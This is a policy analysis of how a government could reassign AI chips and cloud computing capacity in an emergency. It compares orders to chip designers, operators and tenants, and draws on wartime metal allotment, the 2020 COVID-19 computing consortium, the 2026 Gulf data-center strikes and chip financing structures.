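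| Memory supplier | Three | Nearly all new AI chips outside China | 5–9 months | Very little | Strong for Micron's US business, weak for Korean plants | Spreads shortages to phones and ordinary servers |
| Packager | TSMC leads a handful | Nearly all new AI chips outside China | 2–5 months | Very little | Weak, mostly in Taiwan | Leaves finished processors waiting |
| Server assembler | About ten large ones | Most new Nvidia servers | 1–3 months | Knows the buyer and usually the delivery address | Strong for US plants | Delays other buyers by weeks |
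| Data-center owner | Five have about 71% of compute | Installed chips | Weeks or months if another firm operates them | Knows who leases the chips | Strong for sites in the US | Breaks leases and loan terms |
| Data-center operator | Largely the same five, plus dozens of smaller clouds | Installed chips | Hours or days | Knows the account holder and the broad type of work | Strong for sites in the US | Stops live services in minutes, but is quick to reverse |
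| Tenant | Many thousands; five developers use about 30% | Only the capacity it rents | Hours for its own work; may have no right to admit others | Detailed | Strong for US firms | Falls on that tenant's users |

The designer row is based on Epoch's judgment that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei provide the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power.

TSMC appears to do best on the first two measures because it makes nearly all advanced AI chips. But a rated order does not bind its plants in Taiwan, and although TSMC knows which designer ordered a wafer, it has little idea who will use the chips. An official who asked for the wrong chip also might not find out until the wafers were finished three months later.

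A designer can act faster because some of its chips already exist. Epoch reports that Nvidia had $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30 percent of a recent quarter's sales, though the share that was finished chips is unknown. The buyer then has to install the chips. Epoch estimates that the typical time from purchase to operation at CoreWeave fell from about three months in early 2025 to about five weeks by the end of the year. A government department would probably take longer, because CoreWeave is unusually experienced at installing chips.

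Mistaken orders to operators do the most immediate damage. If an official misreads a customer list and orders an operator to clear 5,000 chips that run a hospital's record system, doctors will notice within minutes. But the operator can usually restore the service the same day, while a foundry can't recover three months of lost production. An official who is unsure of the facts might reasonably prefer to place the obligation on operators, because mistakes there are easiest to undo.

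### When a third party should enforce a rule

Legal scholars have long asked when the law should make one party enforce a rule against another. Reinier Kraakman, in *Gatekeepers* (1986), examined professionals such as accountants and lawyers, who can often stop a client's misconduct by refusing to take part in it. He argued that gatekeeper liability, which penalises such people for failing to stop the misconduct, makes sense under four conditions:

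- Practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter serious misconduct.
- The gatekeeper's private incentives to prevent it are missing or inadequate.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else the wrongdoer could turn to.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Suppose that in a shortage the Commerce Department limits how many chip-hours each customer may use for commercial image generation. It would struggle to penalise thousands of customers, many of them abroad. Operators earn money from every hour they rent out, so they have little reason to enforce the limit voluntarily. They already meter each customer's use for billing, so they could detect breaches fairly easily, though they may have to rely on customers to say what the work is.

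The third condition depends on how many operators the department binds. A customer that CoreWeave turns away can try Nebius or dozens of others. If the limit covers every large operator, and they share enough information to spot a customer with accounts at several of them, most of these alternatives disappear. A chip designer's refusal is harder to get around, because a buyer has few other sources of new chips. But Nvidia has no routine way to see what a customer's tenants are running.

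Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who keep people out of a market, from chaperones, who supervise a continuing relationship. Nvidia is a bouncer when it declines a sale. An operator that rents out computing capacity can be a chaperone because it deals with the customer throughout the rental. A bouncer can enforce a rule about who may buy chips, but a rule about how much compute a customer uses each month needs a chaperone.

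Heavy penalties can also make a gatekeeper too cautious. For example, a neocloud might expect to earn $20,000 from a new customer but face a $10 million fine if the customer turns out to be ineligible. It would do better to refuse if it thought the chance of ineligibility was greater than 1 in 500. Start-ups and foreign universities would probably have the most trouble proving that they were safe to serve, and an allocation authority might be trying to help some of them.

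Kraakman's theory covers gatekeepers who only have to refuse, such as an accountant who won't sign false accounts. Emergency allocation requires more, because an operator that suspends a tenant to free machines still has to get the hurricane forecasters running on them.

### What carbon pricing suggests

Economists who design carbon taxes also have to choose where in the supply chain to collect them. Gilbert Metcalf and David Weisbach calculated in *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (2009) that a US tax collected upstream, at places such as coal mines and oil refineries, could cover about 80 percent of the country's greenhouse gas emissions with fewer than 3,000 taxpayers. Measuring exhaust downstream would involve well over 200 million vehicles.

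An upstream carbon tax works because the carbon in a fuel almost determines the carbon dioxide released by burning it. A refiner doesn't need to know whether its gasoline will go into an ambulance or a speedboat. Where this relation fails, for example because a power plant captures its carbon, the government can give a credit downstream. Some other emissions, including many from farming, depend so heavily on local practice that an upstream tax would miss or mismeasure them.

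The European Union first placed the obligation further downstream. Its emissions trading system, which started in 2005, makes roughly 10,000 power plants and factories account for their own emissions. Each site is big enough to measure individually. For road transport and heating, the EU plans to put the obligation on fuel suppliers instead, because auditing every boiler would be impractical. The better place for an obligation therefore depends partly on the size of the users and partly on how well something measurable upstream predicts what happens downstream.

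An official who knows how many H200s Nvidia has shipped can estimate how much compute they could deliver, but cannot tell whether they will be used to forecast storms or write advertisements. The chip designer is therefore a sensible target for an order that reserves 2 percent of next quarter's chips for public health agencies, but an order about which job should run tonight has to go to someone further down the supply chain.

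Upstream allocation is also harder than upstream taxation. A tax on refineries raises prices all the way to the driver without further government action, but buyers don't automatically pass on a preference for hospitals. If the government makes Nvidia sell 10,000 chips to a cloud company for hospital use, that company can still rent them to the highest bidder unless another rule stops it.

### How wartime planners moved from ratings to quantities

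During the Second World War, American planners first used priority ratings, which military buyers attached to their contracts. By 1942 so many orders carried the top rating, A-1-a, that a steel mill could no longer use it to decide which order to fill first. Planners added AA ratings above it, then AAA above those, but buyers pressed for those too.

Ratings failed mainly because they put orders in sequence without limiting the total ordered. Suppose a chip designer can ship 100,000 chips in a quarter and three agencies each place a top-rated order for 60,000. Every order is valid, but the designer will be 80,000 chips short. Each agency finds out how short it is only when its deliveries are late, and then has good reason to order more and earlier next time. In 1942, ratings left some contractors with metal they couldn't use yet, while others stopped work because they lacked a small part with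 a low rating.

That summer the War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of war industry, made large metal users apply separately for each factory's quarterly supply. Its staff had to judge thousands of applications, often without knowing which weapons the metal would end up in, so they could cut a factory's copper without realising that they were delaying a ship.

The board announced the Controlled Materials Plan in November 1942. It phased the plan in from April 1943 and brought it fully into force in July. The plan covered steel, copper and aluminum, which went into almost every weapon, came from a manageable number of mills and were easy to measure by weight. It worked in five steps:

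1. Each claimant agency, such as the Army, the Navy or the Maritime Commission, estimated how much of each metal its programs would need in the coming quarter.
2. The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed quantity, usually less than it had asked for.
3. The agency divided its quantity among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed part of their allotments on to their subcontractors.
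5. The mills filled orders that carried an allotment.

An allotment capped the total orders an agency could authorise, so an agency given 50,000 tons could not authorise orders for 70,000. In the chip example, the three agencies might receive 45,000, 30,000 and 25,000 chips. They would still get fewer chips than they wanted, but they would know this before the quarter began and could decide which of their own programs to cut.

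The plan also separated enforcing the limit from choosing among uses. The mills enforced the limit because there were few of them, and the Army and Navy chose among uses because they knew why they needed the metal. The board allotted metal directly to manufacturers of standard products that went to many different customers, because tracing every motor to its final use would have taken too much paperwork.

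Priority ratings remained useful for setting the order of deliveries, and they can still work well on their own when few programs have the top rank. Schadlow recounts that in 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave a DX rating to mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq, which put their makers first in line for steel and other critical components. That was one urgent program in a large economy, whereas thirty agencies competing for the same AI chips would be closer to the situation in 1942.

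The plan did not end all shortages. Once the metals were under better control, shortages of parts such as valves and bearings held up production, and the board had to schedule those parts separately. Similarly, a user allotted AI chips could still have to wait for network equipment or a grid connection. Metal was also easier to divide than compute is, since a ton of copper sheet is much the same from any mill.

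The government revived the plan in 1951 for the Korean War, alongside a program to expand supply. Schadlow reports that US aluminum production roughly doubled between 1950 and 1954, which shows that new capacity can take years to build.

### The case for cloud operators

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that governments should regulate AI partly through the firms that provide its computing power. Their concern was the safety of advanced AI models, but most of the measures they proposed for these firms would also help an allocation authority. The firms could keep records of who uses their chips, verify customers' identities and activities, and cut off customers who break the rules.

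They judge operators can already do much of this. An operator can revoke an account because it controls the machines physically and through software. Its billing records and technical data can show how much compute a customer used, and probably whether a large job was training a model or serving users. But the operator can't check the details of a job, such as which data it used, without looking at the customer's code or data.

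During an emergency, an operator could therefore tell an official that a tenant had 8,000 chips on what looked like a training run, but it usually wouldn't know whether the model was meant to design vaccines or sell shoes. To find out, the official would need a declaration from the tenant, which the operator could check for obvious inconsistencies, and perhaps a spot check by someone permitted to see the work. A hospital system asking for priority would also have to accept some scrutiny.

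Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme needs broad international adoption, because AI developers could otherwise move to countries with weaker rules. This matters less in a short emergency, because the chips stay in the building when a customer leaves. A customer that moved its training run to Norway would free some of the capacity the government wanted. The objection is much stronger against a permanent duty, because some companies would probably build their next data center elsewhere if every American operator always had to keep 5 percent of its chips free.

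A more serious difficulty is that operators have interests of their own. Google rents computing capacity to Anthropic and also runs DeepMind, which competes with Anthropic. If the government told Google to free 50,000 chips and let it choose whose work to stop, Google could protect DeepMind's work by stopping Anthropic's. The government could avoid this by naming the affected workloads itself or by setting a neutral rule, such as an equal percentage cut for internal and external users. Either way, it would need good records, including of the operator's own use. Heim and colleagues want their rules to cover compute that a company uses internally.

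The paper's American case study relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report certain large training runs. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the new rule on remote access to chips did not appear until November 2026. However, the five hyperscalers' share of compute rose by eight percentage points in less than two years, which strengthens the paper's case. According to Epoch, CoreWeave also cites an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. An official who could impose an obligation on seven or eight operators would cover most of the American supply.

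### The case for hardware

Lennart Heim also helped write the best-known argument for controlling hardware, so the two approaches don't come from rival camps. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the data, algorithms and skilled people that a developer also needs. It concludes that compute is the easiest to govern because large clusters are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold physical chips, officials can count chips and measure their speed, and only a few companies make them.

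These properties suit allocation too. If the government gives 10,000 chips to one buyer, nobody else can use those chips, whereas any number of people can copy an algorithm. Officials can also check a delivery by counting boxes, which is much easier than checking what a cloud tenant did with a million chip-hours.

Controlling the number of chips does not by itself determine who receives them. Sastry and colleagues note that a production quota would raise prices and hurt users who already struggle to afford compute. They describe an alternative in which the government buys most or all of the leading chips at market prices. This would give it far more say over who receives them, but at enormous cost. Even at an average of $20,000 each, the 16.3 million AI chips that JPMorgan expects companies to ship in 2026 would cost $326 billion.

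Chips that have already left the supplier pose a larger problem. An order to Nvidia cannot redirect an H100 that Microsoft installed in 2024, and in a short crisis nearly all the useful chips will already be installed. Sastry and colleagues discuss future chips that could be controlled after installation because they would run only jobs that several parties had approved with digital signatures. They call the idea speculative and suggest that only extreme situations might justify it. They also warn that remote kill switches could create new security risks. Even a reliable switch would only stop a job, and an operator would still have to start the next one.

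Sastry and colleagues suggest widening access to AI in poorer countries in the near term by setting aside part of the world's existing computing capacity for them at a subsidised price. They think reserving new chips for these countries would often work badly, because many of them lack the electricity and expertise to run the chips.

Their figures also need updating. They cited a market share of over 90 percent for Nvidia, but that figure covered data-center graphics processors, which exclude Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. In April 2026, Epoch estimated that Google had TPUs equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, about a fifth of the world's AI compute. Google designs these chips largely for its own data centers, so officials can't redirect them by reordering Nvidia's queue of customers. Outside buyers may get a larger share in the future. Epoch reported that Broadcom, which supplies the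 chips to Google, planned to sell some to customers such as Anthropic.

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new AI computing power in China, at least when measured by rated speed. An American order to a chip designer therefore has less influence there than it would have had in 2023, though this hardly matters for an emergency inside the United States.

### One need in 30 days and another in 12 months

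Suppose a dangerous strain of influenza appears on 1 February. The health department wants 20,000 H100-equivalents for four months, starting within 30 days, to screen possible drugs. The screening consists of many small, separate jobs, so the chips can be in several buildings.

A new order to a foundry would not help, since the wafers would still be in production in March. Nvidia could find the chips easily. A recent Blackwell processor is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100 on Epoch's measure, so the department would need about 8,000 of them, which is only a few hours' worth of the industry's average shipments in 2026. Installing them would cause the delay. At the ratio Epoch estimates for OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, the chips and their servers would need about 23 megawatts of power. Even if the department had a suitable hall ready, an installation as fast as CoreWeave's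 would take about five weeks, and some of the racks would not be running by the deadline.

Operators could supply the capacity well before the deadline. The department could ask four of them for 5,000 H100-equivalents each, preferably from tenants whose work can pause safely. The total is about 0.14 percent of what the five hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025. Even if only a tenth of their chips were in the right country and suitable for the work, the department would take less than 2 percent of those. The operators would give the capacity back in the summer.

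Now suppose the Defense Department decides on the same day that it needs 100,000 H100-equivalents within 12 months. It wants them in its own buildings and authorized for classified work, and it expects to use them for five years.

Operators are a poor source for this need, even though they have that many chips. The order would take about 12 percent of CoreWeave's end-of-2025 fleet, and tenants would lose the capacity for years. The chips would also be in commercial buildings that lack the necessary authorization. Renting them for a year would cost $4.4 billion at $5 per chip-hour, SpaceX's asking price for H200s. H200s are about as fast as H100s on Epoch's measure.

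A rated order to Nvidia or a server assembler fits much better. The department would need about 40,000 current chips, less than 0.2 percent of the 23.3 million that JPMorgan expects companies to ship in 2027. They would cost $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion at the $30,000 to $40,000 per chip that Epoch used for 2025, before networking, buildings and electricity. If the order set delivery for the tenth month, Nvidia could plan production around it and might not have to take chips from any customer at short notice. Meanwhile, the department would have to find about 116 megawatts of power and get its buildings authorized, and an order to a chip designer would not help with either.

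The answer for the second need would change if many agencies placed similar orders. One order for 40,000 chips would barely delay other buyers, but a hundred orders of that size would take about 17 percent of the year's expected shipments, and most of the agencies would probably ask to be first. Officials would then do better to follow the planners of 1942 and fix each agency's share of the quarter's chips in advance, with the chip designers enforcing the limits.

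## Reassigning computing capacity that is already in use

Cloud operators could provide 20,000 H100-equivalents for an influenza emergency much faster than Nvidia could, but most of those chips would be in use when the health department asked, so the operators would first have to interrupt other customers. How long the switch takes depends mainly on what the chips are doing and how much data the new user brings.

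### From the old job to the new one

Suppose a neocloud has to free 2,000 chips for hurricane forecasters. It starts by looking for work that can stop without much harm. A training run is a better candidate than a service that answers customers live, because nobody is using the model yet and a week's delay costs only money. The operator can usually tell these two kinds of work apart, but it has to ask the tenant whether an ordinary-looking overnight job is processing a hospital's scans, and the tenant has a strong incentive to say the work is vital.

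Some tenants have already agreed that their cloud provider can take back the capacity they rent. Large providers sell part of their capacity at a discount on this condition, and Amazon gives these customers two minutes' warning.

Next, the training program has to save its work by writing a checkpoint, a set of files that holds the model's weights, the optimizer's running averages and the program's place in the data. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters takes up roughly 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes, and storage that accepts 100 gigabytes a second can save it in about two and a half minutes. Most developers already write checkpoints regularly because chips fail. If the last checkpoint is half an hour old when 2,000 chips stop, the tenant loses 1,000 chip-hours, worth $10,000 at $10 per chip-hour. If the program doesn't write checkpoints, stopping it on its ninth day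 loses all the work done since it started.

The operator then stops the job, revokes the old tenant's passwords and keys, moves the machines to a separate network, and wipes their drives and memory. After a bare-metal rental, it should also check the firmware, where a hostile tenant could have hidden code that survives a wipe. If the operator rushes these steps, the forecasters might be able to read a developer's model weights.

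Admitting the new user means creating accounts, checking identities and obtaining any security approval. That approval can take far longer than the other steps, which may help explain the Pentagon's shortage of capacity authorized for classified work.

Moving data in can also be slow. A petabyte takes about 22 hours to transfer over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, and more than nine days at 10 gigabits per second. Adapting software adds further delay. A program written for Nvidia's chips will not run on Google's TPUs without changes, and many traditional weather models run on ordinary processors, so the forecasters could use these 2,000 chips immediately only if they already had a model that runs on them.

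When the emergency ends, the operator wipes the machines again, restores the old tenant's accounts and loads the checkpoint. The training run resumes most easily on the same number of chips, connected in the same way. If the tenant gets back only 1,500 chips, its engineers have to spread the model over fewer machines before they can restart the run.

The owner, the tenant and a reseller can each obstruct parts of this process:

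| Step | Owner | Tenant | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify interruptible work | Rarely involved | Can overstate the importance of its work | Can refuse to name its customers |
| Save the work | Cannot usually block it | Often the only party able to do it | Can fail to pass on the warning |
| Stop the job and isolate the machines | Can block it only with administrator access | Can object under its contract, but cannot keep the power on | Can object under its contract |
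| Admit the new user | Can object if the lease forbids new users or uses | Can object if it has exclusive use | Can object if it has bought the capacity |
| Move in data and software | Cannot usually block it | Cannot block it once locked out | Can block it if its platform manages the machines |
| Restore the old work | Can block it by ending the lease | Can refuse to come back | Can resell the capacity to somebody else |

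A valid allocation order would give the operator an answer to most of these objections, because they are contractual. It would do less about the tenant's technical control over saving its work. On some recent chips, a tenant can encrypt a job even while it runs, so the operator can stop the job but cannot make a usable copy. Still, a tenant that refuses to save its work mostly harms itself, because the operator can switch the machines off anyway.

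### Estimating usable capacity

An official can make a rough estimate of what an operator could hand over by multiplying four numbers:

usable capacity = installed chips × share that can be interrupted × share compatible with the new work × share meeting its security requirements

In an example with invented figures, an operator has 100,000 chips. Live services and critical customers occupy 60,000 of them, so 40,000 can be interrupted. Of those, 20,000 have enough memory and a fast enough network for the new work. That work uses hospital records, and 12,000 of the 20,000 chips are in buildings approved for medical data.

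100,000 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 12,000 chips

The same operator could offer 19,000 chips for storm forecasts based on public data, where the security share might be 95 percent, but only 400 for classified work, where it might be 2 percent.

Each share has to be a share of the chips left after the previous step, because averages for the whole fleet can mislead. Half of this operator's fleet might have the fast network, but training runs tend to occupy those machines. If 75 percent of the interruptible chips have the fast network, the hospital estimate rises from 12,000 to 18,000.

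Switching users also takes time. Twelve thousand chips deliver about 2 million chip-hours in a week, but if moving data in takes a day and restoring the old work takes half a day, the new user gets about 1.6 million.

Preparation can raise the result without adding chips. If the operator got more of its buildings approved before the emergency, raising the security share from 60 to 90 percent, the original 12,000 would become 18,000.

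### The COVID-19 consortium of 2020

The United States has reassigned computing capacity in an emergency at least once, by voluntary agreement. On 11 March 2020, IBM and others in supercomputing began discussing how to help with the pandemic, and on 22 March the White House announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. The founders included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NASA, two universities and five national laboratories. They promised researchers free computing time without signing a formal legal agreement. According to *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (2022), the group's own account, members declared their intent and took part at their own risk, without liability to one another.

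The consortium started with 16 systems, 34,000 graphics processors and more than 330 petaflops, CIO Dive reported. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.) It grew to 43 members with 50,000 graphics processors and over 600 petaflops, a speed that roughly 9,000 H100s would match at the high precision used to rate supercomputers. That total is the capacity members could draw on. The amount used for COVID-19 research may have been much smaller, but this is hard to check because the members had no time to set up shared accounting.

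Researchers applied through a system that the National Science Foundation already used for almost 2,000 requests a year. A scientific panel judged each proposal's merit, and a panel of the members providing the machines matched the approved ones to suitable computers. The researcher then went through the host's own approval process, which typically took a day or two. The first proposal arrived on 24 March, and the first project started on 26 March. By autumn 2021, the reviewers had considered more than 180 proposals, and over 100 projects were running or complete.

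The consortium supported over 115 projects, which had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products by the end of 2021. Researchers learned much about the virus and possible drugs, but the consortium described its direct, near-term effect on the pandemic as "mixed". Work on patients went worst. The groups doing it often had little experience with supercomputers, struggled to get patient data and had weak links to front-line medicine. The consortium tried to correct this in November 2020 by concentrating on research that could help patients, according to VentureBeat's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium pivots to treatment research* (2020). It also could not support proprietary work without formal agreements, which probably made it less useful to drug companies.

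The COVID-19 HPC Consortium gave researchers free computing time, but this delayed other scientists' work. The White House National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) acknowledges that moving machines to pandemic research held up other projects. The consortium's members had no agreed way to choose which work to delay. They also had no plan for winding down, and the consortium shrank as applications dwindled. Its closing notice allowed researchers with active allocations to finish using them.

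### A reserve that stayed on paper

The council wanted a standing National Strategic Computing Reserve so that officials would not have to improvise again. It modeled the reserve on the Merchant Marine and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines commit aircraft to the military for emergencies. Providers would sign agreements in advance. A program office would write the rules for activating and closing the reserve and run at least one exercise a year, and a separate federal body would approve each activation.

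The plan for federally funded computer centers was to pay for extra capacity when they bought a new system. The council estimated that they would need about 20 percent more. A center that needed 10,000 chips would install 12,000 and use them all for its ordinary work. In an emergency it would give up much more than the additional 2,000, perhaps half the system. At 20 percent, an agency that spends $500 million a year on computing would pay another $100 million, far more than the $4 million a year the council estimated for the program office and its software.

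The council's public consultation drew only seven responses. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, argued that a provider should not be able to opt out once its machines matched a need. It also warned that the emergency might disable the reserve's own computers.

The government set up a pilot office but, as far as public records show, no working reserve. In August 2024, 20 experts, mostly from government, held a tabletop exercise on two imagined disasters, a liquefied gas spill in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) described the reserve as "not yet an operational entity". The participants had not settled how large a disaster should activate it, or whether it should help responders plan evacuations as well as support researchers.

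They worried more about legal authority than about technology. They thought engineers could solve most technical problems fairly quickly, but that an agency might need months to get permission to share its machines, even in a crisis. As of February 2026, NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, listed no activity by the pilot office after a workshop in March 2025.

### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

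Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three zones far enough apart for one to survive a local accident, but a war can hit several zones at once. The strikes affected two of the three zones in the Emirates, and outages spread to banking and payments, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026).

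On 2 March AWS expected recovery to take at least a day. By 30 April its estimate had risen to several months. On 15 September it announced that it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of its Emirati zones. The Bahrain region had gone completely offline in April after losing a second zone. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that work on the other two Emirati zones continued. Nobody outside Amazon knows how many AI chips were involved, since the company does not usually disclose even how many data centers it has.

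AWS told customers to move their work to other regions, restore it from remote backups and redirect their internet traffic. Customers had to do much of this themselves, though AWS's support staff helped those who asked. Careem, a Dubai company, moved overnight, according to a summary of Ars Technica's *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers*. The same summary puts the charges AWS waived at $150 million. Most customers had moved elsewhere by September, but those whose only copy of their data was in Bahrain had no backup to restore.

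The advice sometimes reached customers through another company. Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026), a status page for a software service that runs on Amazon's machines, told Red Hat's customers on 2 March to recover their systems in other regions, ideally in Europe. An official who asked AWS for a list of affected hospitals could have missed a hospital that dealt only with Red Hat.

Nobody seems to have decided publicly whose work came first. AWS's notices urged all customers to leave without ranking them, and press coverage does not mention a government order to rank them. AWS may have helped some customers sooner than others, but it has not said whether it did. Companies with recent backups and engineers who had rehearsed a move probably recovered first, so a well-prepared games company could have been running again before an unprepared clinic.

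Moving AI work would have been harder. A payment system might need a few hundred ordinary servers, which a large cloud can usually find. A training run on 10,000 H100s needs 10,000 suitable chips close together, and in the shortage of late 2026 another customer would probably have to give them up. The strikes also support Hewlett Packard Enterprise's warning. A country that keeps its emergency chips and the checkpoints of the work interrupted to free them in the same metropolitan area could lose both in one night.

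### Volunteers, contracts and orders

A government can ask operators to volunteer capacity, pay them in advance to reserve it, or compel them to provide it.

| Method | Time to the first usable machines | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pool | About two weeks from nothing in 2020; days once it exists | Good while members share the aim and can spare the capacity |
| Capacity reserved by contract | Potentially hours, if the parties have rehearsed | Good up to the amount paid for |
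| Compulsory order | Six to twelve hours for an operator's answer in a disaster, then the technical work; longer if it contests the order | Reaches unwilling firms, but depends on valid law and a competent operator |

The consortium worked quickly because its members already had supercomputers, many of them publicly funded, and agreed on the cause. Commercial operators would find it harder to donate computing time now. At $5 per chip-hour, lending 10,000 chips for 120 days would cost an operator $144 million in lost rental income, and it would have to break promises to paying customers. Volunteers can also leave, which is tolerable for research but dangerous for a service that hospitals depend on every day.

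Reserved capacity avoids this problem if the contract names the machines, sets a notice period and penalises failure. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet suggests that such an arrangement can last. Airlines get peacetime government business in return for their commitment, and the military has activated the fleet three times, most recently for the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. AI chips have no comparable record, so the hours in the table are a guess based on the technical steps.

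The cost of reserving chips for an emergency depends on whether they stand idle until then. Keeping 10,000 idle would cost $438 million a year at $5 per chip-hour. If a 20 percent discount (an invented figure) persuaded tenants to accept interruption, the government could secure the right to use the same chips in an emergency for about $88 million a year. The tenants would also have a reason to save their work often and keep a copy elsewhere.

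Compulsory orders are slowest when officials don't know which jobs can stop, which chips suit the new work or which buildings have approval. An operator acting in good faith might need days to find out, and a reluctant one could use the same questions to delay longer. A government could shorten both delays, even without paying for a reserve, by requiring operators to keep this information up to date and rehearse a handover each year.

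## Rental, resale and who holds control of a data center's chips

A data center's operator often doesn't own the chips it runs, so it could rehearse a handover every year and still not know whether its contracts allow one. A lender may have a claim on the chips, and a customer may have reserved them for three years and rented half of them to others. Such contracts divide the six elements of control, from legal title to the power supply, among firms that may never have dealt with one another.

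Firms accept this complexity mostly to raise money. At Epoch's prices for 2025, 10,000 chips cost $300 million to $400 million before networking. Few cloud companies have that much cash to spare, and lenders want something to seize if they aren't repaid.

### Companies that exist to own chips

Investors and lenders fund a special-purpose vehicle that buys the chips. Lenders like this arrangement because the operating company's other creditors usually can't claim the chips if that company goes bankrupt.

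On 24 October 2026, SpaceX committed to a very large deal of this kind, under which it will lease AI hardware from an entity managed by the investment firm Apollo. OKDIARIO's *Es oficial*, which goes through SpaceX's regulatory filing, reports that the entity will buy the hardware and SpaceX will choose the data centers. Principal payments will total about $40 billion. Each delivery has its own lease of five years to five years and three months. Every quarter, SpaceX pays in advance one-twentieth of the delivery's cost, plus interest and some running costs. The leases should start when the chips arrive in the first half of 2027, according to Sriram's *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing*.

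By December the plan had two entities between the lenders and SpaceX. UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* reports that Saturn Funding Trust would issue $40.2 billion of securities and pass the money to another company, which would buy the chips and lease them out. The trust would owe the debt and the other company would own the chips, but neither is likely to be able to log in to the machines. El Cronista's *El sueño espacial de Musk choca con sus prestamistas* cites a Moody's report that SpaceX plans to put the chips in American data centers that it mostly owns, controls and operates. An allocation order would therefore have to go to SpaceX.

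The lease also has "hell or high water" terms, which stop SpaceX from backing out of it. Such terms normally require the lessee to keep paying even if it can't use the equipment. If a government took over the chips for a month, SpaceX would probably still owe the rent. The owner and its lenders would lose nothing at first, so they would have little reason to resist. SpaceX would want the government to compensate it for the lost month.

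The lenders worried more about where the chips would go. El Cronista reports that they tried to stop SpaceX from launching the chips into orbit, where Musk wants to build data centers, because they could not recover the chips from there and sell them after a default. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) reports that the final contract may not contain a written guarantee. A limit on location could obstruct an official who wants to move chips to a secure building, but it wouldn't matter if the chips stayed in place and only the work on them changed.

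An investment vehicle can also own a data center's building without owning its chips. In October 2025, Meta and funds run by Blue Owl Capital formed a joint venture for Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana. The funds own 80 percent of the venture, which owns the buildings and long-lived equipment such as power and cooling systems. Meta leases the site, manages the property and supplies its own computing hardware. The funds are therefore poor recipients for an order about the chips, even though they own most of the venture.

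### Selling chips and renting them back

In a sale and leaseback, a company sells equipment it owns and immediately rents it back from the buyer. The company gets cash, the machines stay where they are, and the same engineers keep using them.

xAI financed chips through a fund called Valor Compute Infrastructure. In January 2026, Apollo (2026) announced that it had led $3.5 billion of financing for the fund's $5.4 billion purchase of computing equipment, including Nvidia GB200 chips, for lease to an xAI subsidiary. Apollo called the arrangement a triple net lease, in which the tenant pays for maintenance, insurance and taxes as well as rent. Nvidia invested in the fund as a limited partner, so it has a stake in chips that it designed and sold. That stake probably gives it no say in what runs on them, since limited partners normally stay out of management.

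Chips that a company has sold can still count as its own in its accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that an xAI subsidiary called CTC sold chips to Valor and leased them back for its own data centers, and that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, called this a "failed sale leaseback". Under American accounting rules, a sale counts only if the buyer gains control of the asset. Otherwise the seller keeps the asset on its books and records the cash as a loan. JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall*, a weaker source, says that CTC kept operational control and that about $9 billion went onto SpaceX's balance sheet as debt to a related party.

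For an official trying to find who can reassign these chips, the balance sheet is a better guide than the bill of sale. But balance sheets aren't reliable guides in general. A representative of the rating agency KBRA expects the Saturn debt to stay off SpaceX's balance sheet, UA.News reports, even though SpaceX will run the machines in both cases. SpaceX will still have to record lease liabilities once the leases begin.

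### Loans secured on chips

A company can also keep its chips and pledge them to a lender, who may seize them if the company defaults. CoreWeave has borrowed this way many times, usually through a separate subsidiary for each loan.

CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes a loan of up to $8.5 billion that the company arranged in March. The borrower, a Delaware company called CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, pledged nearly all its assets, and its immediate parent pledged all the shares in it. After a default, the lenders could therefore take over the whole borrower, including its chips and customer contract, without having to remove servers from racks. CoreWeave's own guarantee covers only specified "bad acts". Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion also support the loan.

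Lenders normally can't reassign a chip before a default, but their terms can make an operator reluctant to do so. Under the March loan, defaults include a change of control and certain adverse events affecting important contracts. From July 2027 at the latest, the borrower's cash for debt payments must also be at least 1.15 times the payments due. Suppose it has $120 million for payments of $100 million, a ratio of 1.20. An emergency order that reduced its income by $6 million would lower the ratio to 1.14 and put it in breach. US law shields a firm from liability for damages when it obeys a valid order, but a lender demanding early repayment could argue that it is not claiming damages.

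In August, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about five years, but the customer contracts behind it last three years on average (CoreWeave, 2026). CoreWeave will have to renew many of these contracts or find new customers before it has repaid the loan. An official who knew when the contracts expired could ask for capacity as it came free, without interrupting anyone's use.

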